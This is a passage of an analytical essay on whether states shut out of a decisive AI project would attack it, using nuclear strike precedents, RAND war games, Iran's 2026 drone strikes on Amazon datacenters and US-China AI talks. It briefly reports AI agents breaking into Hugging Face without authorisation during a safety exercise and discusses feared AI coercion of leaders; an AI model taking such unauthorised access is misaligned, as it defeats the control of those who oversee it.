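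Iran has responded mainly by keeping inspectors out. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Since the attacks, Iran has kept them away from the bombed sites, though it allowed a visit to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. At the board's November meeting, four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iranian officials say inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and the United States has met Iran's conditions. They also accuse the attackers of using the inspectors' findings as a pretext for war.

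Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in the autumn of 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's report on Grossi and the absent inspectors (2026). This is encouraging for the attackers, but the reason for it is unclear. Iran's leaders may have given up, or they may lack money and parts. They may also have learned from Iraq to avoid rebuilding at bombed sites. The US State Department has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American intelligence has gaps it wants to fill.

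### How much time the attacks gained

Researchers studying whether bombing slows proliferation, as Kreps and Fuhrmann do in *Attacking the Atom* (2011), have to estimate how long a program would have taken if nobody had attacked it. Most of the disagreement comes from this step, and published estimates differ greatly.

| Attack | Shortest estimate of the delay | Longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| On China, studied in 1964 but never carried out | 4 years | 5 years |
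| On Osirak, 1981 | None, and perhaps an earlier bomb | 15 years |
| Stuxnet | Almost none | 2 years |
| On Iran, June 2025 | A few months | 2 years |

The fifteen-year figure comes from Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister. Reiter quotes him but does not believe him. The estimate for China is probably so narrow because only one planner made it, with poor information.

An attack seems to delay a nuclear program most when the program is young. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with little equipment may find the cost of starting again unacceptable and may struggle to find new suppliers. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and it has engineers and officials whose careers depend on continuing. According to the brief, attacking such a state may speed up its progress toward a bomb.

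The 2011 brief uses Iran as its example of a state that might speed up its nuclear program if attacked. Iran is not known to have built a bomb in the seventeen months after June 2025, so the warning has not come true so far. But Iraq's activities took years to come to light, and inspectors have been absent from Iran for almost the whole period.

A coalition a year from switching on its guardian would resemble the more advanced nuclear programs. Its engineers would know how to build the system and would have saved copies of most of what they had trained, much as Iran had its uranium stockpile. To cause the longest possible delay, an excluded state would have had to attack several years earlier, when it had much weaker evidence that the project mattered.

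The attacker can strike again, as Israel and the United States did. According to the Belfer brief, repeated strikes are probably not a lasting solution, and any strike should be combined with an offer that addresses the target's fears. Iran, Iraq and Libya all offered at some point to trade their nuclear work for better relations with Washington. An excluded state would struggle to offer the coalition anything as valuable as a guardian.

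### Weak targets and great powers

The countries that were attacked were weaker than their attackers, while the Soviet Union and China were great powers. But neither great power had tested a nuclear weapon when American officials considered striking it. The Soviet Union's size and its army's ability to overrun Western Europe protected it. China could threaten Taiwan, and its facilities were deep in the interior. A nuclear-armed coalition would have all of these protections in addition to its nuclear weapons.

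Fear of retaliation was clearly part of American thinking about China. LeMay and Robert Johnson both wrote about it, although Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign of such an effect in their larger sample. It is impossible to say whether this fear alone would have prevented an attack, because there were other reasons for restraint. The strong targets had more sites to destroy, and by 1964 American officials had come to think they could tolerate a Chinese bomb, while Israeli leaders never thought that about an Iraqi one.

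Five cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. If strength made no difference and two of the five escaped attack by luck, the chance that those two would be the great powers is still one in ten. Iran also accounts for two of the three attacks, and people remember these cases because they were dramatic.

The attackers' strength relative to their targets matters more for judging what an excluded state might do. Israel and the United States were stronger than Iraq and Iran, and both had nuclear weapons, which their targets lacked. A state shut out of a guardian project would more likely be attacking a stronger opponent. The nearest nuclear precedent is Iraq's missile attack on Dimona in 1991, which Iraq launched when it was already being bombed and had little left to lose. The Soviet Union never tried to end the American nuclear monopoly by attacking during the four years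 it lasted.

### A guardian instead of a bomb

Leaders have come to accept threats they first thought they could not live with. Kennedy's circle thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, and twenty months later Johnson's circle accepted it. An excluded state's officials might also begin with alarm, commission a study and decide to accept a guardian. So even if a guardian threatened the state more than any foreign bomb has threatened anyone, the state would not necessarily be less patient.

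Planners in an excluded state would have trouble reusing Robert Johnson's argument that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because American forces would still be able to destroy China. If the guardian could disable the excluded state's missiles, an honest planner there would have to conclude that the state could not tolerate the project. A planner who believed the missiles would still work could reuse much of Johnson's study.

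Having time to study the problem helped restrain the United States from attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964. Kennedy first demanded action before anyone had properly studied what a Chinese bomb would mean, and calmer analysis took well over a year to reach the White House. If an excluded state had only a year before the AI was switched on, its leaders might have to decide while they were still frightened. A short deadline would also make an attack harder to plan. The Joint Chiefs needed about four and a half months to plan the bombing of China's facilities, and their plan relied on intelligence that was badly wrong.

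Cyber operations change the old pattern most. American officials looked hard for a deniable way to damage China's program and couldn't find one that would work, but a capable state today has several. The sparing of great powers is therefore good evidence about whether a state would bomb a powerful rival's program, but rather poor evidence about whether it would sabotage one, because nobody in 1964 had that choice. Stuxnet shows that a government will use a cyberweapon when it has one, but the target was Iran, which could not do much in return. A coalition with the world's best AI would probably find the damage sooner than Iran did and could do more to punish it.

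Better intelligence might not prevent a mistake like Baotou. The Americans had spy planes and satellites over China and found most of the important buildings, but they went wrong because they assumed the Chinese would follow the same route as everyone else. An excluded state might similarly watch the coalition's largest datacenters while the decisive work happened at a smaller one.

The Soviet Union's refusal to help effectively ended the American debate about attacking China. Khrushchev was quarreling with Mao, but he would not be seen plotting against another communist state. If China were excluded from a decisive AI project, it would have similar reasons to ask Russia for support, or at least for a promise not to exploit the crisis. Russia might be excluded too, and would have less reason to refuse than Khrushchev did.

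## War games, scenarios and expert estimates

Some analysts have studied the AI case directly by applying theories of war, estimating probabilities and running war games. Several consider war unlikely, and they also suggest that the state most tempted to attack may be the one that already has the advanced AI. Nearly all of this work concerns AGI, which might be much weaker than a guardian superintelligence.

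### Why the builder might attack

Burdette and Demelash asked what could lead a state to start a preventive war over AGI. They developed a framework of variables and analysed three scenarios, first in a working paper and then in a RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes the report's four key variables:

1. the kind of power shift the state expects
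2. how well different ways of preventing it would work
3. what each of them would cost
4. how inevitable the state thinks conflict with its rival is.

Both versions put the probability of war low in absolute terms. Both also find that a state is more likely to act to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The working paper compares the likelihood of preventive war in these two cases, while the later report compares the likelihood of preventive attacks, which need not lead to war.

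A state facing a foreign monopoly has more to lose than a state that might have to share its own, but the size of the loss affects only the first of the four variables. The other three may make the state that has AGI more likely to attack. That state knows that the technology works, its rivals do not yet have the same weapons, and it may expect its AI to protect it from retaliation. A state without AGI has to guess whether the foreign project will succeed, and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

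In an invented example, both states weigh an attack in the same way:

| | The builder attacks to keep its monopoly | The excluded state attacks to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival's project will succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Loss if it does | 40 | 100 |
| Chance that an attack would stop it | 70% | 40% |
| Expected benefit of attacking | 22.4 | 12 |
| Expected harm from attacking | 10 | 20 |

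The builder attacks but the excluded state does not, even though the excluded state stands to lose more than twice as much. The excluded state would attack only if it thought the project had more than a 50% chance of success. The builder would hold back if it expected more than 22.4 units of harm, which it might if its rival's nuclear missiles still worked.

According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, the only country with AGI might be tempted to start a war before anyone else had it. The country could use AGI to perfect hypersonic missiles, pilot millions of combat drones and overwhelm its enemies' cyber defences, so it might be ready to win a war almost immediately.

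The first builder of AGI probably wouldn't gain a large military advantage immediately. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, which RAND published with Perry World House (a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania), Fearon, like Mazarr, expects that turning an AI's designs into working weapons would take time. A rival might also have AGI by the time the weapons were ready, in which case the builder's monopoly on the technology would have given it little military advantage.

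A coalition building a guardian AI would be doing so to preserve a monopoly. The guardian's first act might be to shut down advanced AI work in other countries, perhaps by disabling their datacenters. An excluded state would regard this enforcement as an attack, and would know the date to expect it.

In the example, suppose the excluded state's leaders think there is a 50% chance that the coalition will attack them anyway and do the same 20 of harm. They can then expect to suffer 10 if they wait, so striking first and suffering 20 adds only 10 to their expected harm. That is less than the benefit of 12, so striking becomes worthwhile. The coalition can make a similar calculation about them. Fearon thinks a planned attempt to disarm a nuclear power is unlikely, and worries more about this kind of reciprocal fear in a severe crisis or the first days of a war.

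The coalition might also attack early to protect its project. Mueller notes in his chapter that a state can defend its AI by damaging a rival's means of attack before the rival uses them, though this could start a major war between the United States and China. If the coalition broke into the networks of the excluded state's cyber units, the excluded state could easily mistake this defensive operation for the start of an offensive.

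### Which beliefs raise the odds

According to the passage that Import AI quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country to keep its lead.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that people who advise governments may make an attack more likely if they convince leaders that powerful AI will transform the world. But if they say little, leaders will be unprepared when the technology arrives. Mueller advises a country that is leading the race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces when its rival is already nervous. He acknowledges, however, that the American government has little influence over such claims compared with AI companies that want to attract investment.

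A coalition that announced a guardian could not follow this advice, because announcing one would mean claiming that the system could overrule every other state's AI program.

Mueller groups the powers that enthusiasts expect from AGI into four kinds: weapons and cyberattacks that nobody can defend against, a defense against even a large nuclear strike, explosive growth, and the ability to manipulate a rival's political system. An excluded state's leaders could be frightened without believing in all four, but some should frighten them more than others.

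A rival's growth by itself should worry a nuclear power least. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a much richer opponent. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has failed to make it give them up. An excluded state fighting for its independence would likewise accept a high risk of nuclear war.

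Fearon suggests countermeasures for most of the imagined AI threats to nuclear forces that he discusses, but he admits that he isn't sure what anyone could do about an AI that can brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Although he considers mass mind control fanciful, an excluded state that took it seriously could not rely on its missiles, because the people who would have to launch them might no longer want to.

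Most leaders would be unsure about all of this. Mueller examined the effects of such uncertainty in an earlier RAND paper, *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which classifies responses to a rival that seems about to win and concentrates on preventive action. Mueller thinks that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

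Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the attack would harm the state that launches it. A state will act on weaker evidence when acting does it little harm, so uncertainty should encourage sabotage more than missile strikes.

### Does a faster race help?

The Perry World House volume contains conflicting views on how the speed of the race to AGI affects the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments do not know how far their rivals have got. She argues that a fast, open race could be safer than a slow, murky one, because everyone would form similar expectations. She also expects AGI to improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

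Miles Brundage argues in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger. Companies competing with each other already neglect safety and security, and the consequences get worse as their systems become more capable.

Kreps's argument works better if several countries reach AGI than if only one does. An excluded state would not have the improved predictions, and it might not trust a forecast from the coalition's machine. A faster race would shorten the period of guessing but also the time for negotiation. In the bargaining models, a state could be bought off over six years but not over one.

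Openness about a project does not guarantee that rivals will agree about its military value. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same system and disagree about who was ahead. A secret cyberattack could make this worse, because the victim might enter a confrontation unaware that its forces were already compromised, and both sides could then expect to win.

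Fearon draws a more hopeful conclusion about the same technology. If commanders know that an enemy may have penetrated their systems, they will be less sure that any complicated operation will work, which should make them slower to start one. He calls this a mild force for peace, provided that both sides have roughly equal abilities. The effect depends heavily on whether commanders suspect an intrusion, because those who don't may be badly overconfident.

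### Why frightened leaders might still hold back

A frightened state starts a war only if it also decides that attacking is a good idea. Mueller thinks discussions of AI pay too much attention to the fear and too little to the decision. Wars between states are rare even though hostility between them is common, so deterrence must usually work. He sees no reason to expect it to work less well for disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

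Like Delaney, he thinks that China might prefer copying an American AGI to stopping the project. Its leaders would then need spies inside the American laboratories, and an attack would hinder the spying. They might also doubt that the American government could control a privately owned AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise write that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

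Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he expects countries to take more than a few years after that to build it into their economies and armed forces. On this view, a state that had lost the race would still have time to respond. A guardian could remove that time. If it worked as intended, China could not follow the leader at all, so the plan to copy would have to succeed before the guardian was switched on.

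Attacks are hardest to deter when the attacker has little to lose by trying. One way to discourage an attack is to make it likely to fail, but Mueller notes that this works poorly if the attacker would lose almost nothing in the attempt. Suppose that stopping a project is worth 10 to an excluded state. If a missile strike would bring the state losses of 5 whether or not it succeeded, the strike makes sense only if its chance of success is above 50%. A cyberattack that would bring losses of 0.1 is worth trying at anything above 1%, and the state can try again next month.

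Threatening to respond in kind would not do much to deter an attack either. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook for a queen. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, though Mueller takes some comfort that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage.

The coalition could also try to make peace more attractive. Mueller suggests that a multinational project might reassure China even if it excluded China, as long as Chinese leaders expected America's allies to restrain Washington. So an excluded state might fear a coalition less than a project belonging to one powerful rival. This would depend on the smaller members having a real say in what the guardian did, rather than only providing land for datacenters.

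In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe look for a way to tell military AI from civilian AI without inspections that would expose a country's secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to enforce standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that would make military systems recognisable. An excluded state would benefit if it could check the markings too, but otherwise the cartel would look much like the coalition it already feared.

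### Putting numbers on the risk

The 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage implied by Delaney's estimates seems much more alarming than the conclusions of Burdette and Demelash.

The two views are compatible, because Delaney's figure includes cyberattacks and covert damage to datacenters. His list of methods runs from hacking through assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions, and he thinks China is much less likely to use the more extreme ones. If one in twenty of these campaigns led to war, the chance of war would be about 2%. Most people would call that low, but it would be very high for a war between nuclear powers.

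Delaney stops well short of certainty, mostly for institutional reasons. Chinese officials may find futuristic predictions of American dominance hard to take seriously. Even officials who accept them might find it psychologically and institutionally difficult to order the first attack. He adds that attacks on American datacenters would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

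He also considers why China might have less to fear than it thinks. A decisive advantage would let the United States get its way against any opponent, but it might choose not to subdue China, because doing so could distract it from its own rapid growth and deprive it of a large trading partner. If a few Chinese warheads survived, they could also destroy some American cities.

One of his suggestions for reassurance is that the United States could write into the published rules for its AI that the system must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. This resembles the idea of building the coalition's promise into its guardian. He suspects that the Americans would not want to accept such tight constraints.

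### An American cabinet hears about a Chinese project

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to test how people might react to such news. The players simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, where cabinet-level officials prepare advice for the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the players consider options their staffs have presented.

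The Two Moonshots scenario comes close to the case of an excluded state, with the United States as the one excluded. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have achieved AGI and asks the government for direct support.

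Many players wanted to speed up American AI. They often called for capital investment and looser energy rules, and looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. An excluded state with no strong AI industry would not have this option, so we can infer little about its behavior from the players' preference for racing.

The players' beliefs about the technology strongly influenced their choices. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage took more interest in options that could help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Players who gave more weight to safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. This fits the report by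 Burdette and Demelash, though the players were Americans and may have heard the same arguments from the same experts.

In the most worrying result, players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. When American officials considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964, those slow processes gave them time to change their minds. The leaders most inclined to attack an AI project may also skip the staff work that would have led them to reconsider.

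Players also had trouble judging technical claims, such as whether China could reach AGI in a year and whether the American company had already reached it. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. An excluded state's leaders would have to make the same judgment about a foreign laboratory that had no reason to help them.

In their main findings, Predd and colleagues report what the players argued about, but not how many favoured sabotage or a strike. Even a count would be weak evidence, because there were only six runs. If none of the six groups had recommended an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39%, since at that rate all six would decline to recommend one about one time in twenty.

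RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations of this kind. Running more simulations reduces the effect of chance but does not correct for bias from the game's design. For example, players who choose from a list of options are more likely to recommend sabotage if it is on the list. Players also know that nobody will die if they are wrong, which could make them bolder or less frightened than real officials.

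### Games with an opponent, and a written scenario

In Two Moonshots, China's actions were written into the scenario. Other games have players on both sides. In Intelligence Rising, teams represent governments and AI companies and develop increasingly powerful systems over several turns. Drawing on 43 games played over four years, its facilitators stress that races were destabilising and that much depended on international cooperation.

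A game with a live opponent is better at revealing misunderstandings. One team may build defences and be surprised when another treats them as preparation for an attack. But the designers still have to decide how likely a cyberattack is to succeed. If they make success easy, players will attack often, and the number of attacks will partly reflect the designers' assumptions.

A written scenario has no independent players whose choices can be counted. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known story of an AI race between the United States and China. In it, Chinese spies steal one of the leading American company's models, and the American president responds by authorising cyberattacks on China's main AI project. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already improved its security. American officials also plan strikes on Chinese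 datacenters, but they don't carry them out in either of the story's two endings.

The story is consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader may attack first, but it is not evidence for that view, because its authors decided what both governments would do. Its sequence of events is still plausible, and much of the debate about excluded states leaves it out. A state that is behind may steal the technology because theft seems safer than sabotage, and the theft may then give the leader a reason to attack.

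## What governments have said and done

No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from becoming decisive. But Iran has bombed datacenters during a war, and the United States has restricted chip sales to China. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have also begun to talk about AI accidents.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Iranian drones hit datacenters run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Amazon said that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power.

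Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. This works because accidents rarely happen in two zones on the same day, but an enemy can hit both at once. Kahn (2026) reported that banking and payment services failed. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

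Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle datacenter in Dubai. Iran then declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate military targets. According to the Modern War Institute article, the list included many of the world's largest datacenter owners.

Iran struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the UAE and Bahrain in retaliation during a war already under way, so these were not preventive attacks. It also hit airports, ports and residential areas, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud, so Iran may have hoped to disrupt military work. But there is no sign that these sites were training a frontier model, and destroying them would barely have slowed American AI. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters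 were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The closest nuclear parallel is Iraq's wartime bombing of Iran's Bushehr reactor in the 1980s.

The strikes are still a warning to any coalition that puts datacenters on its members' soil. Iran hit Amazon facilities in two countries that host American bases but had not joined the attack on Iran. A government in that position might ask the coalition to provide missile defences or put the datacenters elsewhere. Despite the danger, investors attracted by cheap energy are still putting money into Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments are committing to sites of several gigawatts.

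Iran's attack is weak evidence of how much an excluded state would fear the consequences, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and hitting a datacenter added little to its danger. A nuclear-armed state at peace would be risking far more. The strikes may have had a greater effect on what governments consider normal. Delaney described kinetic strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside the present rules of conduct. The Uptime Institute, cited by Tom's Hardware, considers the March strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. They give other governments a precedent for such attacks, at least in wartime.

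### An American proposal to study intervention

The American proposal that caused the most alarm appears in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published in August. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official. He considers four phases of competition between the United States and China:

1. both are pursuing AGI
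2. one is on the cusp of AGI
3. one has AGI and the other does not
4. both have it.

The excluded state with a year to decide is in the second phase. Stokes expects each phase to bring different choices and risks, but he warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI does not arrive at a distinct moment or if outsiders cannot observe its arrival. Officials might then not learn that their rival was close to AGI until it already had it.

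*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as writing that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's AGI through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar ladder of escalation, but here the United States would be the state escalating.

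Stokes recommends an exercise in which players would explore what might lead the United States to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and by what means. Some headlines, such as TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, made the report sound like a call for war, but the players could decide that the United States should not intervene at all. Robert Johnson's 1964 study reached a similar conclusion about China's nuclear program, and the United States did not attack. Stokes supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists only to examine the consequences, and does not forecast it, though Wilkins writes that the report assumes AGI is inevitable.

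The headlines had some basis. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive measures. That goes beyond a discussion exercise, and Chinese planners could reasonably see it as preparation for an attack. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, and raising AGI in diplomatic talks with China.

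Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, which is the belief that would best justify a strike. He argues that its owner would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. To do that, AGI would have to perform valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. An official who accepted this argument would have a good reason to wait before risking war over a Chinese AGI.

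China's Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, responded with an angry commentary that equated talk of using force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. The commentary does not establish the Chinese government's position, just as Stokes's proposals are not American policy. But the newspaper also warned that such ideas could become policy when think-tank staff join the government. That fear is reasonable, since Kurt Campbell, a co-founder of CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. An excluded state may therefore take a think tank's proposals as a sign of what the coalition will do.

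### What Washington expects from AGI

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT. Three ideas became popular in American policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to get it would gain lasting dominance. The last two are close to the first premise of *The Manhattan Trap*. In November 2024, a commission that gives Congress non-binding advice on China listed as its top recommendation a program to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

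The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the American strategy in this plan assumes a decisive race with Beijing. That may be right, but governments also talk about winning races in batteries and electric cars without expecting the winner to disarm the others.

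Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes President Trump calling "super intelligence" a far more accurate name for artificial intelligence. He seems to mean the whole technology, including today's chatbots, so his enthusiasm for the term is not good evidence that he has in mind a future system that could overpower every rival.

The American government has not consistently acted as if it believes in decisive advantage. Successive administrations have restricted China's access to advanced chips, which fits that belief. But in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. If he expected the first AGI to settle the rivalry with China permanently, a quarter of the revenue would be very little to accept in return. He may instead have thought that the sales would keep Chinese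 companies dependent on American chips, which makes sense only if the competition will last many years.

### What Beijing expects from AGI

Stokes considers four interpretations of how far China's policy pursues AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and perhaps it never will.

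Other specialists disagree about how much weight Beijing gives AGI. Chan (2026), a China scholar at Brookings, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not trying to achieve AGI. By contrast, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* traces an interest in general intelligence through Party and government documents since China's national AI plan of 2017. It describes the state mobilising its own institutions, leading laboratories and companies together.

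People who think China is pursuing AGI and people who doubt it can both cite official documents. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which already exists. The "AI+" policy that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It aims for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, targets a government could meet without building anything close to AGI.

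The targets fit Chan's interpretation better, but public documents are limited evidence, because Chinese leaders preparing for a decisive AI would have little reason to announce it in a policy on adopting AI agents. Chinese companies also publish many of their models for anyone to download, and Xi Jinping has endorsed an open AI strategy. This doesn't look like an attempt to gain a monopoly, but a country that is slightly behind might also do it to win customers, and could stop publishing if it took the lead.

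The Chinese and American governments might therefore respond differently to being excluded. If Chinese leaders mainly want AI for factories and public services, they would at first be less alarmed by a foreign project than Americans who have spent years discussing decisive advantage. In the RAND exercises, players who believed in such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. But outsiders know far more about American fears, because American think tanks publish their plans and Chinese military planners generally do not. A coalition that announced a guardian would give China's leaders a reason to reconsider what AI could do.

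### Chip controls and theft

The United States first imposed broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes the controls as half of a strategy to bring the United States closer to AGI and push China as far back as possible. American investment and partnerships increase computing power at home and in friendly countries, while the controls limit China's supply.

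US export controls are a peaceful form of prevention. They show that the United States will give up some trade to slow a rival's AI, which suggests that it takes the power shift seriously. But it might not use force if the controls failed, since states restrict exports of many technologies that they would never bomb a rival for developing.

Chip controls probably make an American attack less likely while they work, because they are a much less dangerous way to preserve a lead. Their effect on China is harder to predict, since they hinder its efforts to catch up but may also convince its leaders that the United States intends to keep them behind permanently. The American oil embargo of 1941 had a similar effect on Japan, whose leaders concluded that they had to fight soon or give in. China needs chips less urgently than Japan's navy needed oil, since it can make some of its own and rent others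 abroad. The United States can also offer to relax the controls in return for restraint.

The American lead over China in AI seems to have narrowed so far. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says estimates of the lead in frontier models have fallen from 12–14 months to about two or three, and argues that rivals can and will copy any AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) finds that China's shortage of computing power is real but that its AI industry is adapting. Anthropic, an American company and not a neutral observer, blames smuggled chips and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's outputs. It wants the United States and its allies to stop both and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

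The size of the American lead affects what an attack could achieve. Suppose sabotage delays the American project by six months while China's own work continues undisturbed. China would be three months ahead if it had been three months behind, but still 18 months behind if it had been 24 months behind. A larger American lead would make sabotage much less useful for catching up. It would also make China less likely to win by racing, so an attack meant to stop the project altogether, or to force a negotiation, might look better by comparison.

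The theft of AI technology is weak evidence of a motive to attack, because governments and companies also steal many commercial secrets that nobody expects to decide a war. As Mueller pointed out, a state that is copying a rival's AI also has a reason not to attack that rival. If Anthropic's proposal worked, China would lose this easy way of keeping up. Better security is still sensible for the United States, since a stolen model could be dangerous in itself, but it would be safer if China also had some other assurance that it would not end up powerless.

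### Talks about AI accidents

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried a report by the state news agency Xinhua on discussions between the two sides. Xi then visited Washington, where the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

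China's Foreign Ministry described a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. Asked about Trump's preferred name, it said China "respects the US side's wording" and that all parties could discuss the matter further. This official response was much milder than the commentary in the *Global Times* and did not commit China to Trump's view of the technology.

By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States had established an AI dialogue with China and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control.

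The incident channel is mainly for accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one event that might trigger its use is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. This had already happened in July 2026, when almost 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo notes that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

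A channel for reporting AI accidents could stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for sabotage, but it might also make unreported incidents look more suspicious. Suppose 100 AI intrusions cross the border, 95 of them accidents and 5 deliberate attacks. Without a channel, each has a 5% chance of being an attack. If governments report 80% of the accidents and none of the attacks, 19 accidents and 5 attacks go unreported, and an unreported intrusion has a 21% chance of being an attack. A saboteur could also report an attack as an accident. Governments would still judge most cases correctly through the channel if both sides usually told the truth, but they would need a way to check each other's reports.

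Exchanging test results could help with the fear that the builders will lose control of their AI. In the bargaining example, this fear was a strong reason for attack only when the two sides disagreed about the danger. If officials from both countries saw the same tests, they might disagree less. Chinese officials might become more alarmed if the tests showed that an American system was unsafe, but the Americans would have the same evidence for stopping.

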